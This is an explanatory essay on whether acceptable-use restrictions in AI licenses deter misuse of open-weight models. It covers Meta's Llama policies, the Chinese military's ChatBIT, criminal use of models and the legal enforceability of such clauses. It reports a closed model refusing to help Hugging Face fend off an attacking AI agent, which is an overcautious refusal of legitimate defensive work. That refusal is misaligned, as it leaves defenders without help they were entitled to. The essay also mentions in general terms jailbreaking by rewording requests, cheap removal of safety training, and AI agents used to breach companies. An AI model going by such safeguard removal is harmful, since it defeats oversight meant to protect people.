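# The argument that AI use restrictions bind only law-abiding users

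## Use restrictions and what happens to them after a model is downloaded

A use restriction is a clause in a license or terms of service that forbids using an AI model for stated purposes, such as developing weapons, committing fraud or harassing people. Developers attach these clauses to models that run on their own servers, and many also attach them to models they publish for download. A person who downloads a model has a complete working copy, and the developer can't see how they use it. Critics argue that the clause then restrains only people who would have behaved well without it.

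### Weights, licenses and acceptable use policies

A trained AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and a fairly generic program uses them to turn a user's request into a reply. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A hosted model stays on servers run by its developer or another company, and users can only send requests to it.

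Some ordinary computers are now strong enough to run these models. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page accompanying the download, describes two compressed versions. The smaller one takes up 16.8 gigabytes, fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and needs no network connection. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on a pair of desktop computers.

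Copyright reserves certain acts, such as copying a work, to its owner, and a license lets other people do them on the owner's terms. Software developers have long used a few standard licenses. Two of these, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone copy, change and sell the work if they keep the notices attached and meet a few similar formalities, and neither limits what people may use it for. AI developers who want such limits usually list the forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy (AUP).

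An acceptable use policy (AUP) becomes binding when the developer includes it in another document that the user has to accept, as Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. For a hosted model, that document is normally the terms of service, which the user accepts when opening an account. For downloaded weights, it is normally the license, which lets the user copy and run the model only on condition that they follow the policy. Klyman distinguishes AUPs from model cards, which describe a model and often name uses its makers did not intend but are not enforceable contracts. He also distinguishes them from model behavior policies, which govern what the model should answer or refuse rather than what the user may do. It is unsettled whether a court would hold a downloader to such a license, partly because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights at all.

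### Meta's policy for Llama

The license for Meta's Llama 3.2 requires users to obey applicable law and follow the acceptable use policy, which Meta "incorporated by reference", making the separate document part of the agreement. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy by doing so, without having to sign anything. Users also agree not to let others use the model in ways the policy forbids.

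Meta groups the forbidden uses of Llama under four headings. The longest covers breaking the law or violating other people's rights, including terrorism, child sexual abuse material, human trafficking, harassment, unlawful discrimination in jobs or housing, practicing a profession such as medicine without a license, collecting sensitive personal data without legally required consent, and writing malicious code. Another covers activities that risk death or bodily harm, including military and nuclear applications, espionage, illegal weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. A third covers deception, including fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews, and passing off the model's output as human work. Under the last, people who build a system on Llama must tell its end users about any known dangers.

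Many of the policy's prohibitions repeat the criminal law. A trafficker or terrorist who breaks the policy has already committed a far more serious offense than breaching a license. Other entries prohibit conduct that is often legal, such as working for an army or running a power grid. Lawyers at defense contractors and utilities are the people most likely to notice those entries.

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta kept the structure and added terms that bear more directly on the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* extends the military clause to materials and activities covered by two US statutes, one on biological weapons and one on chemical weapons. It also forbids users to circumvent or remove safety measures, or to switch on functions that Meta has disabled. Another new clause forbids connecting the model to outside tools designed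 for unlawful or harmful purposes.

Both versions end with a request to report violations to a dedicated Meta email address, LlamaUseReport. Meta has separate channels for reports of technical faults, risky output and security bugs. The policy lists no penalties and describes no procedure for handling reports. It also doesn't mention monitoring by Meta, which would hardly be possible for a model running on other people's computers, so detection depends on someone noticing a violation and reporting it.

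### What a developer can do about a forbidden use

Suppose an online merchant uses a language model to write several thousand fake reviews, which Meta's Llama policies explicitly forbid. What happens next depends on where the model runs.

If the model is hosted, every request and reply passes through the company's servers. The company can record this traffic and use software to scan it for signs of abuse. A few thousand glowing reviews of the same kettle from one account are not hard to spot. The company can block the request, warn the merchant, cap the number of requests the account may make, or suspend the account, all without going to court. Klyman notes that AUPs typically authorize such sanctions. Chinese rules in force since 2023 go further and require providers to act against illegal uses by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. Once the company closes the account,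 the merchant loses the tool, at least until they open another account or find another supplier.

Hosting does not guarantee enforcement, though. Klyman cites several studies in which researchers got hosted models to produce forbidden content by rewording their requests, and concludes that developers of hosted models probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. Little is public about how hard they try. Klyman's shorter post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes a 2023 survey which found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. A hosting company can still monitor use and cut off access, whether or not it does so well.

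If the merchant downloads the weights and runs the model on their own machine, the developer receives no record of their requests and has no account to suspend. The developer may still learn about the reviews if a competitor complains to its reporting address, an employee talks, or a journalist traces the reviews to the merchant. Each of these depends on luck, and the reviews may not show which model produced them. A developer that does find out must then identify the merchant, write to demand that they stop, and, if they ignore the letter, decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money. Meanwhile, the model keeps working because the developer can't disable a file on someone else's disk, and the merchant may have given copies to others before the letter arrives.

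In an intermediate case, a company other than the developer runs an open-weight model as a paid service. Muse Spark Open, for example, was available on its first day through Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and several similar platforms. These platforms can see requests and close accounts, as any host can, but they would be enforcing another company's policy. Klyman points out that the platforms have AUPs of their own, that the policies of the developers they distribute differ widely, and that there is little evidence of platforms filtering requests to match each developer's restrictions. The merchant who wants no oversight can also avoid the platforms by downloading the model.

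### Why technical safeguards do not settle the matter

Developers supplement legal terms with two main kinds of technical safeguard. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. When a company hosts the model, the weights and the filter stay on its servers, so users can try to prompt the model into complying but cannot alter the weights or the filter.

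Once a model is downloaded, the user controls both its refusal training and any filters around it. The refusal training is part of the file, which the user can alter. The freedom to adapt a model is a large part of why people want open weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch-day article from the company that runs the main website for sharing models, includes guidance on training the model further on one's own hardware. A filter works only if the person running the model installs it and leaves it on. Meta strongly recommends running Muse Glimmer inside a larger system with additional guardrails suited to the use. A company building a customer service tool has good reason to follow this advice, but someone planning a fraud has none, and nobody else can install the guardrails for them.

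Developers can still strengthen a model's built-in safeguards before releasing its weights. Meta said open weights raise considerations of their own, so it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, and it reported strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured. These safeguards matter for people who run the model without modifying it, probably the great majority. The only remaining barriers for anyone willing to tamper with the model are the skill and effort required and the clause in policies like Llama 4's that forbids tampering. That clause is itself a use restriction on downloaded weights, so it has the same weakness as the others.

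### How common use restrictions are

The practice was widespread by early 2024. Klyman reviewed the AUPs of 30 developers as of that April and found 127 distinct restrictions. The twelve developers that published the weights of their main models listed an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Among the twelve, Meta and Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each listed 44, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six.

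Open developers wrote the most restrictions on average, even though they are the least able to enforce them. Klyman offers three explanations. Many open developers copy a standard license that already contains a long list of restrictions, and those with no policy at all are left out of the average. Adding a prohibition also places little burden on a developer that will seldom be able to enforce it.

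The lists of banned uses did not reflect how serious the harms were especially well. Twenty-six of the 30 policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 21 banned content harmful to children, but only seven mentioned weapons. Every policy also had a general ban on illegal content, which would cover building a biological weapon, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, Klyman reads the prominence of misinformation as a sign that some developers were responding more to political and reputational pressure than to an assessment of harm.

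The standard licenses that open developers copied are mostly Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which allow free reuse of a model except for a list of forbidden uses. The idea dates from 2018. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, measured its spread on Hugging Face, where each model has its own folder, or repository. In September 2022 they found 209 repositories under a RAIL, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0% of 174,163. Only the Apache license was more common. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 license, which has its own use restrictions.

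These figures count repositories, and a repository can hold a model that hardly anyone runs. RAILs dropped to fourth place when ranked by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses, and McDuff and colleagues observe that some of the most popular models did not use them. Image generators were the largest group of RAIL-licensed models, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion's adoption of such a license. Part of the growth therefore probably reflects people who published variants of Stable Diffusion and kept its license without thinking much about forbidden uses. Others chose a RAIL deliberately. One of the four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed described being torn between wanting to release work openly and worrying about what people would do with it.

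Broad use restrictions are far from universal among leading open-weight models in 2026. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a September comparison of eight vendors, lists acceptable use policies for Llama 4 and Tencent's Hunyuan, but plain Apache or MIT licenses for Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Mistral 3. Meta, which also makes Llama, released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

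### The objection and the replies

Critics of use restrictions on open-weight models argue that users intent on harm can ignore them once the weights are on their own machines, so the restrictions bind only people who would not have done the forbidden thing anyway. Defenders answer that a rule, a warning or the risk of a sanction can still deter some people who might otherwise do something forbidden. They add that a published restriction shows engineers, companies and lawmakers which uses the developer considers unacceptable. A restriction can also give a website that hosts the model a stated ground for removing it. And it may protect the developer from liability when someone misuses the model, by recording that the user had agreed not to.

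## The objection that malicious users ignore the restrictions

Legally, a use restriction applies to everyone who accepts the license, fraudsters included. Critics who say it binds only law-abiding users mean that it doesn't change what the others do. For open-weight models, their argument goes like this:

1. A use restriction changes what people do with a model only if they are willing to follow it or afraid of what will happen if they don't.
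2. People set on a harmful use are not willing to follow it.
3. People who run downloaded weights have little to fear from breaking it.
4. Therefore the restriction changes the conduct only of people who posed little danger.

The claim that malicious users do not fear enforcement is stronger for downloaded models than for hosted ones, whose users can lose their accounts. The worst uses are already serious crimes, so a license adds little to the penalties the law threatens. Someone prepared to risk decades in prison will hardly worry about a claim for breach of contract. The claim is less convincing when the user is a company with a known address, money in the bank and employees who might report it.

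The first premise covers only the user's decisions. Defenders who want a restriction because it sets norms, supports takedowns or protects against liability can therefore accept all three premises. Defenders who say that restrictions deter some users have to dispute the argument.

### Who a restriction could move

Suppose three people download the same model. A fraudster wants it to write phishing emails. The fraudster is a committed actor, a user set on a harmful use whom no license term would dissuade. An online merchant is considering generating some fake reviews and isn't sure how serious that would be. The merchant is a persuadable user, who might do something forbidden but whom a rule, a warning or the risk of a sanction could dissuade. A teacher wants help with worksheets and is a compliant user, who would not do what the license forbids even without the restriction.

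By definition, a restriction has no effect on the fraudster or the teacher, so it can affect users only through people like the merchant. In its strong form, the objection is that restrictions prevent no harm by users at all. That is true only if no users are persuadable, or if none of the uses a license would deter are harmful. The three premises establish neither condition. Fake reviews do cheat people, and finding out how many merchants are persuadable requires evidence about deterrence.

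The objection is probably more accurate for weapons than for spam. A restriction might dissuade a merchant who is tempted by fake reviews, but the same merchant would comply with a ban on making nerve gas anyway, having probably never considered it. Few people are undecided about mass murder, and a software license seems unlikely to change what many of them do.

Some persuadable users also want to do forbidden things that are harmless or useful. Meta's Llama policy prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure. If an engineer at an electricity company drops a sound plan to monitor substations with Llama because of this, the restriction has changed the engineer's behavior without making anyone safer.

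Critics sometimes use the same words to make two weaker objections. One is that restrictions prevent some harm, but very little. A defender can accept that, since a clause takes almost no effort to write. The other is that restrictions do more harm than good, for instance by discouraging legitimate research or giving the public a false sense of security. To establish this, a critic has to show actual harm, because a useless clause might do none.

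In July 2026, a safeguard hindered a defender without stopping the attacker, which is the kind of problem these critics have in mind, though the safeguard was technical and not a license. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face discovered an autonomous AI agent was attacking it and asked a closed model for help. The model refused because of its security guardrails, so Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to help fend off the attack.

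### Stallman's version

The objection predates AI licenses. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, made it about ordinary software in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012). The movement holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose, and Stallman was answering developers who wanted licenses to rule out certain purposes.

Stallman considers license clauses against fraud and torture. He argues that a clause against fraud would be "superfluous" where fraud is a crime, because a free program does not protect a fraudster from prosecution. Torture is different because governments often condone it by their own security forces. But the state's own courts enforce a license, so a state that wants to torture will ignore the license. Stallman notes that US courts have dismissed torture victims' suits on grounds of national security, and he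 expects that they would dismiss a software developer's suit too.

The remaining cases are private activities that are legal but that some developers dislike. One of Stallman's examples is a license proposed by the animal rights group PETA, which would have forbidden using a program to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. He doubts that the clause would be enforceable, since free software licenses rest on copyright, which was not designed to control use. He also thinks it would be wrong even if it worked, and compares it to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. He does not predict that users would ignore the clause. A meat processor or a medical laboratory might well obey it, and that possibility is part of what worries him.

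Stallman therefore argues that restrictions are futile against some users and harmful to others. He expects criminals and states to ignore them. Everyone else would have to check the conditions on hundreds of software components before starting a task, until most gave up and bought proprietary software.

He does leave developers one form of control, which is choosing what functions to build. That works reasonably well for a program with separate features. But a language model that can write a polite business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and the developer can't remove one ability by leaving out a feature. The closest a developer can come is to train the model to refuse, which anyone who downloads it can undo, or to keep the weights unpublished.

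### The objection aimed at Meta

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, only to approved researchers. Within days, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask what the company had done about the leak and to request any takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters it had sent. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they argued that a company can update a centralized model in response to abuse, whereas Llama "will always be available to bad actors".

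The senators objected to releasing the model at all. Someone can agree with them that the weights are permanently available to criminals and still think a license should forbid crime. But their point supports the premise that downloaders have little to fear. The leak supports it further, because many people who downloaded the model from BitTorrent had never applied to Meta or agreed to a license.

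*Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, published in November 2024 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described Meta's acceptable use policy as having "no teeth" and treated the company's technical safeguards as little better. It cited a study in which removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200, and noted that people could also download versions with it already removed. Its examples of criminal use included hacking tools on the dark web, many of them built on altered copies of Llama 2, and a ransomware hacker who used Llama to sort through stolen data.

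The newsletter acknowledged that people also get closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude to help with crimes, but said their developers can fix a weakness once they learn of it and ban the person responsible. Its writer asked Meta how it enforced the Llama terms and how often, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement. Meta may have sent letters that never became public, but a penalty nobody has heard of deters few people, so the lack of public cases supports the objection either way.

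### Chinese military researchers and Llama

The *Transformer* article followed a Reuters investigation that provides the best-documented example of the objection. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on military dialogues. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant for gathering intelligence and answering questions relevant to operational decisions, and they hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

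Meta's terms forbade military use and espionage. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. Reuters mentioned no action by Meta against the researchers.

This use was easy to detect because the researchers had published their work and named the model they built on, as scientists normally do. They evidently expected no trouble from Meta, and it's hard to see what Meta could have done. Suing a military academy in a Chinese court would have run into the problem Stallman described, and Meta had no way to remove the weights from the academy's computers.

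The case is less informative about harm. ChatBIT's training set contained only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, took ChatBIT more seriously. It reported that the model beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. Those measures are a weak test of a military system. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

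Other Chinese institutions were also working with Llama. The Jamestown analysts describe a study at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defense conglomerate, in which Llama 2 helped choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In simulation, it improved the jamming system's scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, a weapons manufacturer under US sanctions, were exploring Llama 2 for simulated battles, and police researchers were studying Llama for summarizing reports and setting priorities. The analysts called Meta's license restrictions "paper tigers", and the description fits for these institutions. But these cases don't show whether other engineers read the terms and chose a different model, since those engineers would not have written a paper about that choice.

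Within days of the Reuters report, Meta relaxed the ban for the United States. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Llama was available to US defense and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Deccan Herald reported that this was an exception to the acceptable use policy. Clegg's examples included Oracle using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft problems, and Scale AI adapting it for planning operations. He described some of this work as already under way, so it isn't clear how much the ban had been holding back. But if the ban had kept anyone from military work, it was most likely persuadable users like these, companies with large legal departments and a business relationship with Meta, and Meta turned out to approve of the use it had forbidden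 them.

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Meta, told a Senate hearing that Llama had contributed significantly to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". According to The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests*, a Meta spokesman had already dismissed the Reuters story, saying that one outdated American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as US companies, or faster.

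That reply was self-serving, but it has held up fairly well. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama but did not depend on US models for long. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the preceding six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is few for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and some of the military experts they cite remained skeptical of the technology. Still, the PLA had a domestic alternative by 2025, and Meta's clause mattered even less than before.

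DeepSeek's model license (DeepSeek, 2023), which the company later applied to its V3 model, also forbids using the model "for military use in any way". Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who discussed V3 for small unmanned platforms. The license places disputes under Chinese law and gives courts in Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction, so DeepSeek would have to enforce the ban against the Chinese army in a Chinese court. It also reserves a right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise", but DeepSeek cannot remotely restrict a copy on someone else's computer. DeepSeek released its better-known R1 model under the MIT license, which has no such ban, so many of the contracts may not breach any restriction.

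### What attackers have been using

The objection clearly applies to states, because no court is likely to make them comply with the restrictions. Evidence about criminals is patchier. Much of it comes from companies that sell protection against them, and people who run a model on their own machines leave few traces of how they used it.

Criminals do use open-weight models. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from the security company Flashpoint says that in the first half of 2026, individual attackers increasingly ran automated tools on their own computers, so they had less need to buy specialized AI services on underground markets. A 2026 working document of the Council of the EU reports that many dark-web users still favored Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, because it suits beginners and people with weaker computers. The model's Responsible AI License lists forbidden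 uses, but four years after the release it had not stopped those users, and nobody could withdraw the file.

Many attackers nonetheless continue to use hosted models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) that open models still required considerable technical skill and computing power, so hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also found both criminals and state-backed groups using commercial models. Some automated account creation or pooled many accounts, partly so that a ban on any one would not interrupt their work.

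Forlini reports that in autumn 2026 a hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and broke into about 100 companies, using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so its models can be run locally, but the hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI services charge. This suggests that at least part of the attack ran on hosted services, where a company could in principle have noticed it and closed the account.

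Running a model locally is getting easier. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare discussed a hacker who gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them do much of the technical work. According to the commentary, the same hacker could now get similar automation from Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own hardware and has guardrails that are easy to remove.

These reports support the premise that committed actors ignore license terms. Where they explain an attacker's choice of model, the reasons given are skill, cost and computing power. Attackers also work to evade account bans, which suggests that bans at least inconvenience them, whereas breaking the license on a downloaded model takes no effort. But threat reports cover only people who went ahead. A merchant who read a policy and dropped the idea of fake reviews would never appear in one, so the reports can't show that no one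 is persuadable.

### The reply that murderers also break the law

A common reply is that murderers ignore the law against murder, yet nobody concludes that the law is pointless. If the objection were only that bad people don't follow rules, this reply would defeat it.

The argument also depends on the claim that breaking the rule has few consequences, which isn't true of murder. A killing usually leaves a body, and the police investigate whether or not the killer agreed to anything. Courts can imprison the killer, which deters some people and prevents those convicted from killing anyone outside prison. None of this requires a murderer to respect the law. When someone breaks a developer's license, the developer can at most withdraw permission and sue.

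A closer comparison would be a lease that forbids the tenant to commit murder in the apartment. The law already forbids murder, and a tenant who isn't deterred by a life sentence won't be deterred by a lease. The clause does give the landlord a reason to evict, which has some value if the landlord can get the apartment back. A company that hosts a model is in roughly that position because it can cut off a user's access, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back.

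As the reply shows, critics tend to leave out that laws are also meant for people who are not determined to break them. Most drivers who see a speed limit are neither reckless nor perfectly obedient, and many slow down a little. Dismissing a rule because the worst offenders ignore it assumes that everyone else's behavior is either fixed or unimportant. Critics of use restrictions need evidence for that assumption, just as critics of speed limits do.

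### The comparison with gun control

Americans have had a similar argument about guns for decades. Opponents of gun control say criminals will not obey gun laws, so the laws disarm only people who were no threat. Supporters answer that the laws make guns harder for dangerous people to get and easier for the police to take away. People dispute whether particular gun laws achieve this. The comparison with AI licenses depends on how the laws are supposed to work, and three differences matter.

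The police can detect some gun offenses before anyone is hurt. US federal law bars people convicted of serious crimes from having a gun, so an officer who finds one in such a person's car has found an offense. A typical AI license lets anyone have the model and forbids only certain uses, which usually happen in private. The file on a fraudster's laptop is identical to the one on a teacher's. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

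Gun laws and AI licenses also differ in how they punish violations. Illegal possession of a gun can lead to prison even if prosecutors don't prove that the owner meant to shoot anyone, which adds a substantial penalty to the one for murder. Breaking an AI license mainly exposes the user to a private legal claim.

The most important difference is control of supply. Gun laws place duties on sellers as well as owners. A licensed dealer must run a background check, and one who skips it risks losing the business. The law can therefore keep a gun from a committed criminal, whatever the criminal thinks of the law, because the dealer wants to stay out of trouble. A use restriction takes effect after the developer has given the model to everyone, so it can tell users what not to do but can't keep the model from those who would ignore it.

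Someone can support background checks and still think that use restrictions on downloaded models are useless against criminals. The AI policy most like gun control would be a legal limit on who may publish or obtain the weights of powerful models. Forlini reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others have said governments may need to restrict the distribution and use of open models, partly because of the risk of devastating cyberattacks.

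Such limits would face a stronger form of the objection that gun-control opponents make about the millions of guns already in circulation. Police can seize a gun, but anyone can copy a model file at almost no cost, so seizing one copy leaves the others untouched. There are also many suppliers in several countries. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A single country could still delay access to its own most capable models, but a determined user could use others in the meantime.

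## Whether a developer can enforce a restriction in court

Three of the four replies depend on a credible threat of legal action. A user who obeys a license for fear of a lawsuit must think the developer could win one. A website has more reason to remove a model at the developer's request if the developer has a legal claim. A developer can more easily blame a user for misuse if the user made a binding promise. The fourth reply, that restrictions signal norms, could hold equally well even if no court ever upheld a license.

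In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley reviewed the claims a developer might bring under US law and concluded that most would probably fail. They cite earlier skeptics, including the lawyer Kate Downing, who wrote the 2023 essay *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*.

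### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be the developer's strongest basis for a claim because it applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to any terms. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes, and a user who breaks a condition of the license can lose that permission.

Open-source developers have relied on copyright law for years to enforce their license terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model-railroad software released under an open-source license, a US appeals court held that the terms of such a license can be enforceable copyright conditions. A company that copied the code without following them could therefore be sued for infringement, even though the code was free.

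Jacobsen's case rested on code that people had written, which copyright protects. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright also protects model weights. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would not register material a machine produces without creative control by a human. It compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think a developer who trains a model is in much the same position. The developer picks the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights.

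Henderson and Lemley also point out that US copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Weights arguably fall under that exclusion, since their purpose is to turn an input into an output. The counterargument is that courts protect compiled software against exact copying, even though it is also a string of numbers no human can read. They answer that a compiled program is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

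A developer could claim copyright in something other than the weights themselves. The code that runs the model probably qualifies, but users can swap in other software that does the same job. The training data mostly belongs to other people, and US law protects a collection of data only if someone selected or arranged it creatively, which scraping everything available doesn't do. A developer could also argue that the weights contain stored copies of works it owns. That argument would be awkward, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the same theory about their own works.

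No court had settled the matter when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they present their view as a prediction. They cite scholars who see similar problems in Canada and the European Union. In *GEMA v. Suno*, a first-instance ruling of July 2026 that was not yet final, a Munich court examined a model's weights for copyright infringement. But that case was about whether a model can infringe other people's rights, and a finding of infringement would not by itself give the developer any right in the weights.

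Even if weights qualify for copyright, a use restriction might not work the way Jacobsen's license did. US courts distinguish conditions on a copyright license from ordinary promises in one, and only breaking a condition can lead to an infringement claim. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the broken term must also have some connection to the rights copyright gives the owner, such as the right to copy or adapt the work. A requirement to keep the author's name on every copy has that connection. A ban on writing fake reviews concerns what the user does after copying the model, so a court might well treat it as an ordinary promise that the developer can enforce only under contract law.

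### Who has agreed to the license

A contract binds only the people who enter into it, but US courts require little for that. They normally hold users to terms they accepted by clicking "I agree", even if they didn't read them, but not to terms posted on a website and never brought to their attention. Meta and Stability AI now require a click to download Llama or Stable Diffusion from their official pages. An online merchant who gets Llama from Meta's page and uses it to write fake reviews has probably broken a contract.

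Many people get their copy of a model from someone other than its developer. Those who downloaded the first Llama model from BitTorrent never clicked to accept a license. Henderson and Lemley observe that users regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. They also found a Hugging Face page, run by Stability AI itself, that let visitors use one of the company's image generators without linking to any terms.

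License texts also get lost through carelessness. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes an audit from February 2026 in which Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked at models on Hugging Face labeled with a permissive license, which allows almost any use. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the license text that the license requires. This suggests that a developer can't count on its terms reaching whoever ends up with the file, though the audit doesn't measure how often use restrictions disappear, since permissive licenses seldom contain any.

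Someone who received a copy of a model without seeing the terms can truthfully say they never agreed to them, and a court may accept that defense. In 2024, a judge rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, had broken Meta's terms of use. The judge reasoned that Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in, and so without relying on an account governed by those terms.

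The developer might instead sue whoever passed the model on. But open-weight licenses generally allow sharing, so passing on the file isn't a breach by itself. Some licenses require anyone who shares the model to include the full license text, and an uploader who leaves it out is in breach. The developer then has a claim against the uploader, but not against a fraudster who downloaded the copy. Courts have occasionally held that terms attached to a product can bind its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would help much, because judges dislike such arrangements and the developer may not own anything the terms could attach to.

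### How copyright law can displace a contract

If the merchant did click to accept the terms, the developer's claim would rest on contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. The federal Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

Congress left some things, such as facts and ideas, free for anyone to copy. If a company could forbid copying them by posting terms on a website, it could give itself the monopoly that Congress withheld. Most courts therefore hold that copyright law can displace contract claims even over material it doesn't protect, as long as the material is of the general kind that copyright covers. As a result, the developer of an open-weight model may have no copyright with which to sue for infringement and still have its contract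 claim blocked by copyright law.

To survive, a contract claim needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. US appeals courts disagree about whether the agreement itself is enough:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which sits in Chicago, upheld a license that came with a packaged database and barred commercial use. It held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many other courts have followed it.
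- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit in New York went the other way. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court threw out the contract claim because it amounted to an attempt to control copying.

Henderson and Lemley group the Sixth Circuit with New York and consider the outcome uncertain in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. So the same claim against the same merchant could succeed in Chicago and fail in New York.

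Copyright law can also override a contract that interferes with its purposes, even if the rights the contract creates don't exactly match those under copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data on this ground. X had only a license to its users' posts, and Alsup wrote that it was trying to set up "its own private copyright system". He added that state privacy laws would not conflict with copyright law in this way, because they protect a different interest.

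Use restrictions might survive under that exception. Henderson and Lemley consider them safer than the clauses many AI companies use to forbid customers from building competing models. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. Neither has much to do with copying, so a court could find the extra element that the exception requires.

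By the same reasoning, though, Meta's ban on removing a model's safety measures looks more vulnerable. Altering a model is close to adapting a work, which copyright governs. If courts took that view, Meta would have the most trouble enforcing the one restriction aimed at people who want a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A developer that overcame these obstacles would still need a remedy to seek. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the person who sues for their losses, and Meta may have little loss to show because it gives Llama away. The fake reviews cheated shoppers and honest competitors, who are not parties to the license. Henderson and Lemley say it isn't obvious what remedies a developer could seek. A court might order the merchant to stop. A merchant with a business to protect would probably obey, but a fraudster already hiding from the police has little reason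 to.

### Hacking law and digital locks

Until 2021, a developer might have hoped to enforce its restrictions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act covers people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer, and for years many courts read that to include anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. Breaking the terms of use could therefore be a federal offense, and website owners could sue over it.

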